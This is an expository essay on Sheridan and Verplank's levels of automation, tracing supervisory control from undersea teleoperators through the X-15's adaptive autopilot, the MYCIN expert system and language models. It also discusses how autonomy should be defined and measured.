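# Sheridan's levels of automation and the autonomy of modern AI systems

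## The ten levels and the undersea machines they were written for

The levels of automation are a scale for describing how a person and a computer divide a decision: who proposes the options, who chooses, who approves the choice, who carries it out, and who is told afterwards. The best-known version has ten steps, running from a computer that gives no help to one that acts and ignores the person. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) wrote it for remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Thomas Sheridan was a professor of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), William Verplank was one of his doctoral students, and their 188-page report came out of fifteen months of work for the US Office of Naval Research. The scale was later applied well beyond undersea machines. Johnson, Bradshaw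 and colleagues (2011) think it a poor guide for building robots, but they concede in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that it had a large effect on how robot designers see their work.

Automation is usually defined as a machine, most often a computer, carrying out a function that a person used to carry out. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) adopts this definition, which covers both a dishwasher and a robot arm on an assembly line. It doesn't mention degrees of automation. Sheridan recalled in a later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that people in the 1970s took a system to be either automated or not, and that he and Verplank proposed the levels to counter that view. Engineers already had a list for dividing up work, published by the psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951. It set out what people do better (improvising, exercising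 judgment, noticing faint signals) and what machines do better (responding quickly, applying great force smoothly). But a list of that kind assigns each function to either a person or a machine, so it doesn't cover arrangements in which a computer suggests options and a person picks one.

Much of the current interest in such scales comes from AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take a series of actions towards a goal. Whoever runs an agent has to decide which of those actions it may take on its own.

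The word autonomy has two senses, which Johnson and colleagues call self-sufficiency and self-directedness. Self-sufficiency is the degree to which something operates without outside help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. A Roomba that vacuums a room unaided is self-sufficient. The Mars rover had little self-directedness, whatever it could have managed alone, because NASA's engineers kept it under tight control. The two senses can be put more plainly as capable autonomy, which is what a system can do well without a person's involvement, and permitted autonomy, which is what it is allowed to do without it. Neither follows from the other, since an owner can restrict a capable machine or, more dangerously, let an incapable one run without control. The ten levels describe permitted autonomy, so a machine at level 10 may be very bad at its job.

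### The levels in plain words

The table below puts the scale in plain words. It follows the short list in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), the version most later writers reproduce. The right-hand column marks the three places where the person's role changes most.

| Level | What happens | What changes for the person |
|---|---|---|
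| 1 | The computer gives no help. The person makes every decision and takes every action. | |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options. | |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few. | |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option. | |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves. | **Consent before action.** Silence means no. |
| 6 | The computer announces its choice and goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. | **A limited time to veto.** Silence means yes. |
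| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person. | **News only afterwards, or never.** At level 7 the news always comes. |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person only if the person asks. | The person has to know to ask. |
| 9 | The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to. | The computer controls the news. |
| 10 | The computer decides everything, acts, and ignores the person. | The person has no part. |

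Up to level 4, the computer at most advises, and a person must carry out the action. At level 5, the computer carries it out if the operator approves. Level 6 is a bigger change than it looks, because the computer acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. It will therefore act even if the operator is away, when a level 5 machine would wait. How much protection the veto gives depends on how long the operator has and whether they can understand the proposal in that time, neither of which the level number specifies.

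From level 7 upwards, an objection comes too late to prevent the action, though the person can still stop the next one or repair the damage. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in who decides whether the person is told. The same number therefore measures authority over the action in the lower part of the scale and information about the action in the upper part. The scale does not measure the stakes, so a computer that dims the lights without reporting it rates higher than one that opens a dam and reports it fully.

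The lower levels are also not always in order of how much influence the computer has. Suppose a level 3 computer shows three options out of forty, and the person has no other way to learn what the other thirty-seven were. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power in such a case, and it is hard to say that the person does. Small differences in wording also matter. In the 2000 list, the level 3 computer narrows down the alternatives, but in a version for air traffic control on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety website, it ranks them, which leaves all forty in view. Two designers using different lists could therefore both correctly report level 3 for systems that give the operator very different amounts of control.

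### Divers, submersibles and the case for modest help

In 1966 a hydrogen bomb lay on a steep slope beside an undersea canyon off Palomares, Spain, its parachute still attached and drifting in the current. *Alvin*, a crewed submersible, became entangled while marking the bomb and stayed clear after working free. CURV, a vehicle that operators steered from the surface, made the attachments and brought the bomb up. CURV was a teleoperator, a vehicle or arm with sensors and motors that a person controls from a distance. *Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979) opens with this episode and reports that, within a decade of it, the remote vehicles in operational use grew from a handful of simple ones to more than fifty sophisticated ones. Thurston Brooks was a master's student of Sheridan's, and the machine he built at MIT is the worked example further on.

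Below about 100 metres, divers and submersible crews need elaborate equipment to survive the pressure for any length of time, and the backup systems required for safety raise both purchase and running costs. Brooks and Sheridan cite 39 emergencies, involving 22 submersibles, that endangered or killed people, along with high death rates among commercial divers in the North Sea. Most of the sea floor was too deep for crewed work, and a vehicle has to dive to 6,100 metres to reach 98 percent of it. Brooks and Sheridan estimate that, for a welding job, an unmanned vehicle was the cheapest method per hour on the bottom at every depth below 40 metres.

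That comparison favours the machine, as the two engineers admit, because an hourly cost ignores how much gets done in the hour. Divers worked about four times as fast, on average, as teleoperators with or without a crew, so a remote vehicle has to cost less than a quarter as much per hour before it saves any money. Divers were faster because they were more dexterous, but the engineers expected better mechanical arms and computers to narrow the gap. The case for the crewed submersible was even weaker. A person inside one could feel, hear and handle things outside only through equipment in the hull, so the crew were there mainly to look, and low-light cameras and sonic imaging were starting to do that as well. Stereoscopic vision was the main advantage left, so the operator would lose little by sitting on the ship instead.

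Sheridan and Verplank also considered removing the person from the job with a completely autonomous robot, but rejected the idea for the time being. Engineers lacked both the machines and "the understanding to build such devices", a phrase that Johnson and colleagues quote from the report. The MIT group argued that fixed automation could do the undersea jobs that are the same every time, but that many jobs vary. Failures at depth are expensive, which favours conservative design, and computers were getting smaller and cheaper. The group concluded that the quickest and most reliable course was to add modest computer help to teleoperators and keep a person for planning and the higher decisions.

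In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank described vehicles without a cable as still limited to following simple preprogrammed paths or homing on a target. He proposed a better display for the human operator that laid a prediction of the vehicle's movement over slow video or sonar pictures. He and Sheridan did not expect progress in computing to make such work unnecessary. They wrote that as machines took over some functions, "greater need and demand will be placed upon other human functions".

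Brooks and Sheridan tied how much independence a remote vehicle should have to its communication link. With an instant link, the vehicle needs only a few routines, such as fetching a tool and putting it back. But when the water turns cloudy, a sensor fails or the control signal drops out, it should be able to continue the task, stop, or return to the surface by itself. This specifies permitted autonomy as a set of conditions and allowed actions. A single level cannot express it, because the same vehicle needs one level while the link works and another when the link fails.

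### Supervising, sharing and trading

Supervisory control is the middle course between driving the arm by hand and leaving a robot to work on its own. A person sets goals for a machine, watches it and steps in at intervals, while the machine runs its own control loop, sensing and correcting as it goes. William Ferrell and Sheridan had proposed the idea in 1967 for work in deep space, where signals take so long to travel that steering by hand becomes awkward. They modeled it on the way a supervisor gives staff general directions and gets back summaries. The operator sends a compact instruction rather than each hand movement, as under direct control. A computer at the far end then works out the arm's movements from its own sensors and sends back only what the operator needs.

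Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, distinguish a strict sense of "supervisory control" from a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer must close the loop itself, acting on new information with only blanket authorization from the supervisor. In the broad sense, it is enough for the computer to turn raw data into a display, or a short command into detailed movements, with no immediate feedback. The supervisor may be unable to tell which of these the computer is doing, since everything he or she sees comes through it. Their simplest example is an elevator operator who notices a late passenger and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing.

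Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, traces how such arrangements grew out of teleoperators in six stages:

1. The operator has both hands on the task.
2. The operator works through displays and controls.
3. Computers improve the display and carry out stretches of the task without feedback.
4. The computer answers questions, runs simulations, and closes the loop by itself for short periods.
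5. Those duties go to two computers, one beside the person for planning and diagnosis and one beside the task for speed, with any distance between them.
6. One person supervises several such processes at once.

The supervisor in these later stages typically states goals and constraints as rules: if the sensors show this, do that, otherwise do something else.

The MIT group gave the human supervisor four roles. Planning includes looking things up in the computer's memory and trying an action on a model before ordering it. Commanding can be symbolic, by typing or pressing buttons, or analogic, by moving a joystick or a replica of the arm in the direction the arm should go. Monitoring means watching the displays and making small adjustments. Intervening means taking back direct manual control. Sheridan and Hennessy later added learning from experience. They noted that the supervisor makes adjustments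 at very short intervals, gives fresh instructions after an intervention less often, and revises plans only after a long stretch of learning. They also noted that a supervisor who distrusts a machine spends time checking it, and past some point prefers to do the job by hand. This depends on how trustworthy the machine seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is.

The 1978 report named two ways for a person and a computer to combine their work. If they do one task simultaneously, "we call this SHARING control", as quoted by de Winter and colleagues. If they take turns at it, "this is TRADING control". A computer that shares control can make the operator's work easier or extend the operator's reach beyond what he or she could do alone. When the operator trades control, the computer may back up the operator in case he or she fails, or replace the operator altogether. One car can use both.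 A steering wheel that nudges the driver's hands towards the middle of the lane shares control of the steering, while adaptive cruise control trades control by taking over the job of keeping a distance from the car ahead.

De Winter and colleagues complain that people often misuse the term "shared control" by applying it whenever the automation is imperfect and a human has some vital part. In many of those systems the machine does the work and the person watches, so control has been traded. By their test, control is shared if either party could, under the right conditions, do the task alone. The rapid computer control that keeps some unstable military aircraft in the air therefore does not count as sharing, because no pilot could do it. The ten levels suit trading much better than sharing, because each level assigns a given function to either the person or the computer. No level describes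 a person and a computer turning one steering wheel together.

### Taking a nut off a bolt

Brooks called his machine SUPERMAN, for supervisory manipulation. It began as a master-slave manipulator, in which a slave arm copies the position of a master arm that the operator moves by hand. Brooks connected it to a small computer and a panel of dedicated buttons. An operator could still work the arm manually, or could program it by moving it to a position, pressing a button to record that position, and pressing others for commands such as grasp, open and repeat.

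One of the example programs takes a nut off a bolt. The operator brings the hand to the nut, lines it up and starts the program, which then runs like this:

1. Grip the nut with a set force of 200 units.
2. Rotate the hand half a turn.
3. Pull back along the bolt by 300 units of distance.
4. Measure the force resisting the pull. Above 100 units, the nut is still on the thread: move back in, open the hand, return to the starting position and begin again at step 1.
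5. At 100 units or less the nut is free, and the program ends.

An opening command made the recorded positions relative to wherever the hand was when the program started, so the same program worked on any nut at any angle. A second program dropped the nut into a box whose position never changed. The operator could join the two programs, save them, and then remove and store a nut by pressing one button. The operator could interrupt the computer at any point by pulling on the master arm or pressing STOP. But the master arm stayed still while the computer moved the slave arm, so the two were out of line when the operator took over, and the system had to correct the mismatch before manual work could resume.

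SUPERMAN's whole job, including the decision to remove a particular nut at that moment and by that method, rates level 1 in the 1978 table. At that level, the person gets the options, selects the action and starts it. Here the operator found the nut, chose the program and pressed the button, and the computer suggested nothing. The short list fits less well because its level 1 also has the person take every action, whereas here the arm turned the nut. The list has no level for a person who decides everything and a machine that then does it. A rater who treats the saved program as the computer's recommendation, and the button press as approval, would answer 5. That rating is defensible, but level 1 is the better reading because the operator wrote the program.

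In the force test, the computer decides whether the nut has come off, and so whether to go round again or stop. It reads the force, compares it with 100 and moves, without anyone approving the result or having time to object. The operator learns the result by watching the arm go back for another half turn. The test is at level 7 if seeing the arm move counts as being informed, and higher if only an explicit report counts. The command language also let an operator redirect a jump in the program while it was running. A version of the test that waited a few seconds for such a correction would be at level 6.

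So the same arm is at level 1 and at level 7 within one minute, and a level makes sense only when it is assigned to a particular decision. Averaging the two gives level 4, at which the computer recommends one option, but SUPERMAN never did that.

The two ratings also leave out most of what kept the arm safe. The operator set the grip, the length of the pull and the threshold, and those settings limited the arm more tightly than either rating did. The test could also go wrong. If the grip slipped, the pull would meet little resistance, and the program would register the nut as removed. If the nut spun without coming loose, the arm would keep turning it until somebody pressed STOP, because nothing in the listing counts the turns. Fixing either fault would make the machine much better suited to working alone, but it wouldn't change either rating.

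Handing over the routine parts did help. Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, compared supervisory control with four kinds of manual control: switches, a joystick, and the master arm with and without force feedback, which lets the operator feel what the slave arm touches. There were six tasks, among them fetching a tool, removing a nut, opening a valve and digging with a shovel, and 680 runs in all. They split the time under supervisory control into two parts:

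T = tᵢ + tₚ

Here tᵢ is the time the operator needs to bring the hand to the task and start the program, and tₚ is the time the computer needs to carry it out. tᵢ depends mainly on the starting positions and on which manual control the operator uses to move the hand, while tₚ depends mainly on how complex the task is. Supervisory control beat the switches, the joystick and the master arm without force feedback. The master arm with force feedback was slightly faster than the computer, but its users made more errors.

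The evidence is thin in places. Seven people took part, not all of them in every task, and the one "experienced" subject was Brooks, who had more than 200 hours of practice on manipulators. The tests took place in a laboratory with good pictures and no delay. Brooks and Sheridan expected a larger advantage under poor conditions, the ones that matter at sea, but had not yet tested this. The digging task is still a useful example of how to split work between a person and a computer. The person decided where and when to dig, and the computer did the scooping and dropping. Designing this split did not require choosing a level for the arm as a whole.

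### What the short list dropped

The original table, "Levels of automation in man-computer decision making for a single elemental decisive step", took up three pages. According to Johnson and colleagues, it had one column describing each level, one for the functions of the human and one for the functions of the computer, with arrows running between the last two. A footnote indicated that other variations were possible. Johnson and colleagues redraw level 6, adding a reporting step from level 8 so that one diagram shows every element. The person requests options and the computer gets them; the person asks for a selection and the computer selects an action; the person approves and the computer starts; the person asks what happened and the computer tells them. Each arrow shows one party waiting on the other, so a reader can see what the computer needs from the person as well as what it does.

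The 2000 list kept a shortened form of the first column. The computer is now the subject of nearly every line, and the person's remaining role is to approve, veto or ask. The list dropped the arrows and the footnote, and without the footnote the ten examples look like the complete set. Level 6 also changed in substance. In the 1978 wording, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", a standard that a design can fail to meet. The later wording requires only a restricted time to veto, so half a second would be enough.

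The most damaging loss may be the title's last words, which limited the scale to a single decisive step. Johnson and colleagues argue that researchers went on to apply it to all the activity of whole teams of people and machines. Almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is small enough. SUPERMAN was autonomous at comparing a force with a number. The cars in the Urban Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, were built to navigate a set course unaided, but might have been useless for fetching groceries. On this view, autonomy is a relation between a machine and a task in a given situation.

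The original was also unclear. Its list of functions mixed reasoning, deciding and acting, and it did not include "stop", although level 6 depends on the person being able to stop the machine. Johnson and colleagues show that this level can be read in three ways. By its number, six out of ten, the machine is semi-autonomous. By self-sufficiency, it is fully autonomous, because it can do all the task work. By self-directedness, they say, it has no autonomy, because the person directs everything. "No autonomy" is too strong for a machine that goes ahead when nobody objects, but they are right on their main point, that the number 6 does not specify what the machine can do or how freely it may act.

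Parasuraman and colleagues revised the scale in the same paper that shortened the list, by rating four kinds of function separately, from gathering information to acting. Johnson's group wanted to replace the scale and start from how person and machine depend on each other. When critics said that the levels gave designers no guidance, Sheridan replied in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the 1978 paper had never been meant to provide any. Elsewhere he remarked that people had taken the published descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

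## A thermostat, an adaptive autopilot and an expert system

The ten levels describe who decides what, not how the machine works inside. A room heater, the autopilot of a rocket plane and a medical program from the 1970s show that one doesn't determine the other. A simple control circuit doesn't necessarily belong near the bottom of the scale, a controller that tunes itself in the middle, or artificial intelligence near the top. Some teaching material encourages the assumption that they do. Murphy (2019), in *Automation and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a robotics textbook, associates automation with control theory and numerical signals, and autonomy with AI and symbols, though she expects most real robots to mix the two.

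### A heater that measures its own result

Feedback control means measuring an output, comparing it with a target and acting to reduce the difference. Many household thermostats just switch the heat on and off, but one that varies the heat smoothly makes the arithmetic easier. Its rule is

u = K(r − y)

where r is the target temperature, y is the temperature of the room and u is the heat supplied. K is the gain, the amount of heat the controller supplies for each degree the room is short of the target. The room responds like this:

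y = gu + d

Here d is the temperature with the heater off, and g is the number of degrees that each unit of heat adds. Putting the first equation into the second and solving for y gives the temperature at which the room settles:

y = (gKr + d) / (1 + gK)

With a target of 20 degrees, d = 10, g = 1 and K = 4, the room settles at 90/5, or 18 degrees. The room is 2 degrees below the target, so the heater supplies 8 units, which keep the room 8 degrees warmer than it would be without heating. If somebody opens a window and heat escapes twice as fast, g falls to 0.5 and the room settles at 50/3, or 16.7 degrees. With the heater stuck at 8 units, the room would have fallen to 14 degrees, so feedback prevents two thirds of the drop without any measurement of the window.

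The room never reaches 20, because at 20 the rule would supply no heat. A higher gain narrows the gap (with g = 1, a K of 99 gives 19.9 degrees). Integral control removes the gap by increasing the heat for as long as any shortfall remains. The room settles at exactly 20 whether the window is open or shut, provided the heater is powerful enough. Integral control is still ordinary feedback, because the controller's settings never change.

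In these equations the room responds instantly, so a designer can choose an enormous gain. Real radiators and sensors respond with a delay, so by the time the reading rises, a high-gain heater has already supplied too much heat. It then cuts back too far, and the swings can grow. Every designer of a feedback controller has to choose a gain high enough to hold the target but low enough to avoid these swings.

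### A controller that changes its own gain

In adaptive control, the controller also changes its own settings as the controlled process changes. With the window open, raising K from 4 to 8 brings gK back to 4 and the room back to 18 degrees. A person could make that change with a screwdriver, but an adaptive controller makes it automatically, using a formula called an adaptation law.

One standard law is the MIT rule, which engineers at the institute's Instrumentation Laboratory developed around 1960. It needs a reference model, a description of how the designer wants the system to behave. For the heater, the model can simply be "18 degrees", and the error e is then y − 18. The law is

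dK/dt = −γe(∂e/∂K)

The left side is how fast K changes. The designer picks γ, a positive number that sets how fast the controller adapts. The last factor is how much the error changes when K increases slightly. Together, the factors on the right side move K in the direction that reduces the squared error.

For this heater the last factor is g(r − d)/(1 + gK)², which is about 0.56 once the room has cooled to 16.7 degrees. The error at that temperature is −1.33, so with γ = 1 the gain starts rising at 0.74 per unit of time. The gain rises more slowly as the room warms, and stops at K = 8, where the error is zero. A real controller doesn't know g, so the designer has to replace the last factor with an estimate and, most importantly, make sure the estimate has the right sign.

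Although the law handles changes in g well, it can work badly when u is limited, and this weakness matters later. Suppose the heater cannot supply more than 14 units. With the window open, the room then cannot get above 17 degrees, so the error stays at −1 and the law keeps raising K, although more gain has no effect. When somebody shuts the window, the gain may be far above anything the designer tested. If the room responds with any delay, the heater will swing between full heat and none until the law has brought K down again.

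### The MH-96

The X-15 was a rocket plane launched from a B-52 bomber at about 45,000 feet. It could reach six times the speed of sound and climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air for the control surfaces to push against. It then glided back down through thick air to land. The average flight lasted about 12 minutes, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). In terms of the heater example, g changed enormously within minutes, so a gain that suited the top of the flight was dangerous lower down.

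Two of the three X-15s had gains that the pilot selected. The third, the X-15-3, had the MH-96, an adaptive autopilot made by Minneapolis-Honeywell. It worked like this:

1. The pilot moved the stick. A circuit converted the movement into a desired rate of rotation, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll.
2. Gyroscopes measured the actual rate of rotation.
3. The autopilot multiplied the difference by its gain and moved the control surfaces accordingly.
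4. Meanwhile, a gain changer raised the gain until the surfaces began to tremble slightly, at the edge of instability, and lowered it when the tremble exceeded a set size.

The last step is what made the system adaptive. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, reconstructed it with a formula that amounts to

c = |F(δ)| − k

where δ is the autopilot's signal to the control surfaces, F is a filter that keeps only the frequencies at which instability shows up, and k is the largest tremble the designers would accept. If c is positive the gain falls, and if it is negative the gain rises. The MH-96 therefore needed no measurement of speed or air density to set its gain. It used the tremble as evidence of how strongly the surfaces were gripping the air.

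This worked for most of its time in service. The aircraft responded to the stick in nearly the same way over most of the flight, and the engineers did not need to know its aerodynamics accurately in advance. Pilots rated the MH-96 about the same as the fixed-gain system in ordinary flight and higher in very thin air. On re-entry it removed most of the wobble before the air became dense, which the fixed-gain system usually did not do. In a simulator, engineers altered the X-15's aerodynamics until nobody could fly it unaided, and it still handled acceptably when the MH-96 was operating near the right gain.

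But the gain was often wrong. Turbulence, electrical noise and sharp movements of the stick could all push it down when the pilot needed it high. On re-entry, slack in the mechanical linkage hid the tremble, so the gain stayed at its maximum after the air had thickened. NASA describes two flights on which the pilot briefly lost control in roll. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and pitch commands were using all their available movement. The signals were so large that they hit the electrical limits and masked the tremble, so the gain rose past the safe value, much as a thermostat keeps the heater at full power when a window is open.

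More subtly, the MH-96's good control removed some of the information the pilots used to supervise it. An aircraft's nose normally drops as it slows, and lowering the landing gear changes its balance in a way the pilot can feel. The MH-96 corrected for both automatically. The pilots generally appreciated the help but were uneasy at losing these familiar signs, especially on landing.

### The last flight of the X-15-3

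On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 up for its 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs what happened. One minute after launch, the motor of a scientific probe in a wingtip pod began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Management had never required environmental tests of such equipment, because nobody considered it critical to the flight. Adams reported warning lights, and then that he had lost his pitch and roll dampers. Ground control kept telling him that he was on course and looking good.

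The aircraft was slowly turning sideways. Its main attitude indicator had two modes, and Adams's corrections were consistent with his reading it in the wrong one. He switched to direct control of the small rockets that steered the aircraft in thin air. The procedure also required him to disengage the MH-96, but he forgot. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. At 10:34:30, after three turns, he came out of it upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth between their stops as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up at 10:34:54, and Adams was killed. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace flight accident in which the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control died.

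Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident, and that ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it when the malfunctions appeared. But they also conclude that the limit cycle produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and probably would not have happened if Adams had disengaged the autopilot. The engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain.

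Dydek and colleagues used a simulation to test whether a modern adaptive controller would have done better. They modelled the electrical fault as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. Under a model of the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, spun and went into a limit cycle, much as the real one had. Adams had recovered from the spin, but the simulated aircraft did not. With the new controller, it recovered from the fault and completed the manoeuvre. The new controller works out how much of the error comes from surfaces that have reached their limits, and adapts only to the rest. The same method would stop the heater's gain from climbing when the heater is already at full power.

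They also claim that with today's methods all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe. That is too much to conclude from a simulation of one assumed fault, since a misread instrument and a ground crew that let the flight continue also contributed to the loss. The better controller is still worth having because it removes one of the causes.

Adaptive control is easily confused with adaptive automation, which means changing the division of work between person and machine during operation. Sheridan (2011), in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, set out to sharpen the distinctions between the five ideas in his title, and the X-15 shows why they need separating. The gain changer's adjustments to the gain were adaptive control, and they left the pilot's job the same. Adams later took over the steering rockets, which changed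 the division of work without requiring any change to the controller's settings. The pilot had allocation authority, meaning that he decided who did which part. He could also select modes in which the autopilot held a given attitude by itself, which was supervisory control in the usual sense. A level of automation does not by itself describe any of these changes.

### MYCIN

A knowledge-based system is a program that reasons from stored facts and rules to a conclusion. The best-known early one is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. By the end of the decade it had about 500 rules, which the team had worked out with specialists. One of them, in plain English, runs:

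*If the organism stains Gram-positive, is round in shape and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.*

A Gram stain is a laboratory dye test that separates bacteria into two broad groups. The 0.7 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It records how strongly an expert thought the evidence supported the conclusion and is not a probability.

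MYCIN chained its rules backwards, from the question to the evidence:

1. It began with a goal, such as finding out which organisms needed treatment.
2. It looked for every rule whose conclusion bore on that goal.
3. Each condition in those rules became a smaller question. If other rules could answer it, the program went to them and repeated the process.
4. If no rule could settle a condition, or if it was a matter of laboratory fact, the program put the question to the doctor, who typed in the answer.
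5. It combined the certainty factors, listed the likely organisms and recommended a set of drugs to cover them.

The program multiplied a rule's certainty by that of its least certain condition. If the doctor was 0.8 certain of the stain and sure of the other conditions, the streptococcus rule contributed 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If a second rule supported the same conclusion at 0.4, the program added 0.4 of the remaining gap to certainty, giving 0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.74. A doctor could type WHY to see which rule had prompted a question, or HOW to see what had led to a conclusion. The heater and the MH-96 offered their users no such explanations.

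Victor Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN against doctors in 1979. For ten cases of meningitis, they collected prescriptions from MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, along with the treatment each patient had received. Eight outside specialists then judged every prescription without knowing which had come from a computer. They rated MYCIN's choice acceptable 65 percent of the time, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for the five faculty specialists and 30 percent for the student. MYCIN's prescriptions covered every treatable organism.

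The experts approved of MYCIN's recommendations 65 percent of the time, and of each other's even less often. MYCIN beat the best specialist by just two ratings out of 80, and ten cases of one disease is a small test. Still, the program performed at the level of the specialists it was meant to advise. No hospital put it into routine use, and it never had the authority to give anyone a drug.

### Where a language model differs

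A trained language model has some features of all three machines but works differently from each. It is a network with billions of adjustable weights. During training, a computer feeds it text, measures how badly it predicts the next piece, and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. This is mathematically very similar to the MIT rule, but with billions of weights instead of one gain. Later rounds of training reward better answers.

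Training then normally stops, and people use the model with its weights fixed, whereas an adaptive controller keeps changing its settings while it runs. The model can still respond to new information in the text it receives. Unlike MYCIN, it has no list of rules that a specialist could read and correct one by one. If somebody asks why it gave an answer, it generates more text, which may or may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

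A language model by itself produces text and does not keep a room or an aircraft at a target, as a thermostat or an autopilot does. When a doctor reads the model's suggestion and writes the prescription, the model is acting at level 4. If a programmer connects the same model, with the same weights, to tools and feeds the results back to it so that it can continue, this feedback loop may let it act at a much higher level.

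### Antsaklis's case for a ranking

The control engineer Panos Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, gives the best argument for ranking these methods after all. A system is autonomous, on his definition, if it can achieve a set of goals under a set of uncertainties by itself, without outside intervention. Without uncertainty, a designer could work out every action in advance, and there would be no need for feedback. Autonomy therefore grows with the goals a system can reach and with the uncertainty it can tolerate while reaching them:

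L = M_G × M_U

L is the level of autonomy, M_G a measure of the goals and M_U a measure of the uncertainties.

Suppose the heater's goal is to keep the room at 17 degrees or above. With K fixed at 4, it succeeds as long as g stays above about 0.58. An adaptive heater that can raise K to 16 succeeds with g as low as about 0.15, if it has enough power. The adaptive heater has more autonomy because it can achieve the same goal under a wider range of conditions. For this reason, Antsaklis ranks fixed feedback low and adaptive control higher. Learning, planning and failure detection can extend the range further, and many of these methods come from AI.

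He illustrates the top of the range with a spacecraft whose pilot requests a satellite repair. The highest part of the controller checks whether the repair is feasible, picks a robot and plans the job. The middle part breaks "go to the satellite" into shorter moves around obstacles, and the lowest part carries them out with conventional control laws. The design adds AI-style planning to feedback control without replacing it. *Control and Machine Intelligence for System Autonomy* (Antsaklis and Rahnama, 2018) reprints a task force's view that even a thermostat may count as an intelligent system, though of a low kind.

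This is a sensible account of capable autonomy, and it fits the X-15, where the adaptive system handled thin air better than the fixed one. But the ranking of methods does not always hold. Antsaklis deliberately leaves the method out of his definition, treating autonomy as the goal and intelligence as one way to reach it. If the goal is to keep a room at 20 degrees with the window open, a heater with plain integral control, an older method, does so exactly, while the adaptive heater above only gets back to 18.

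Two systems are also easy to compare only when one tolerates everything the other does and more. The MH-96 handled changes in the air that a fixed-gain autopilot could not, but it could also raise its own gain until it became unstable, which a fixed-gain autopilot cannot do. Deciding which has the larger M_U means weighing one kind of trouble against another, and the formula contains no weights. Antsaklis's worked example for driverless cars shows how much the scores depend on such choices. He measures autonomy by the outside intervention a car needs, and tries two ways of assigning numbers to that intervention. The second-highest of the industry's levels scores 80 out of 100 under one and 5 under the other.

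### Who may act

The larger difficulty is that Antsaklis's measure and the ten levels answer different questions. Rating the machines by the 1978 scale, one decision at a time, gives this:

| Machine | Decision | Level | Changes its own settings while running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with fixed gain | How much heat to supply | 7 or 8 | No |
| MH-96 | What gain to use | 7 or above | Yes |
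| MYCIN | Which drugs the patient should have | 4 | No |

The thermostat turns the heat on and off without anyone's approval. It is at level 7 if a lamp always comes on with the heat, or at level 8 if the householder has to look at a display to see whether the heat is on. The MH-96 autopilot changed its gain without approval, and the pilot usually couldn't feel the difference. MYCIN had by far the most elaborate reasoning of the three, but it recommended drugs and left the decision to a doctor. Feedback, adaptation and AI therefore do not correspond to low, middle and high levels of automation.

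These machines could also move up or down the scale without any engineering. If a hospital had sent MYCIN's recommendations straight to the nurses as orders, the program would have moved from level 4 to level 7 or higher with the same rules. A thermostat that waited for the householder to press "yes" each time before turning on the heat would drop to level 5 with the same K. Antsaklis counts the intervention a system needs to reach its goals, but people often require approval for other reasons, such as legal responsibility or the harm a mistake would do.

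Letting the thermostat act on its own is easy to defend, because a cold room does little harm and the householder can put on a sweater. A useful specification for the heater would state the range of target temperatures, the maximum heat and the temperature at which the power cuts out. The householder could then safely ignore the heater for weeks.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

Whether a machine should make a decision alone may depend on the type of decision rather than the type of technology. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, uses a classification of behaviour by the engineer Jens Rasmussen. Skill-based behaviour is practised, nearly automatic movement that corrects errors as they appear, such as keeping an aircraft level. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored procedure, such as a recipe. Knowledge-based behaviour uses a mental model of the situation to form a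 plan when no procedure fits. Cummings adds a fourth category, expertise, which people acquire by using their knowledge under very different and uncertain conditions.

In her view, skill-based tasks are the best candidates for automation, as long as the sensors are reliable. These tasks are already feedback loops, and people do them worse than machines because their attention flags after 20 to 30 minutes and their muscles respond about half a second late. Driverless mining trucks repeat their routes so exactly that they wear ruts in the road, so their programmers have to add variation. Surgical robots were still under a surgeon's direct control when she wrote, because their sensors were not good enough to close the loop.

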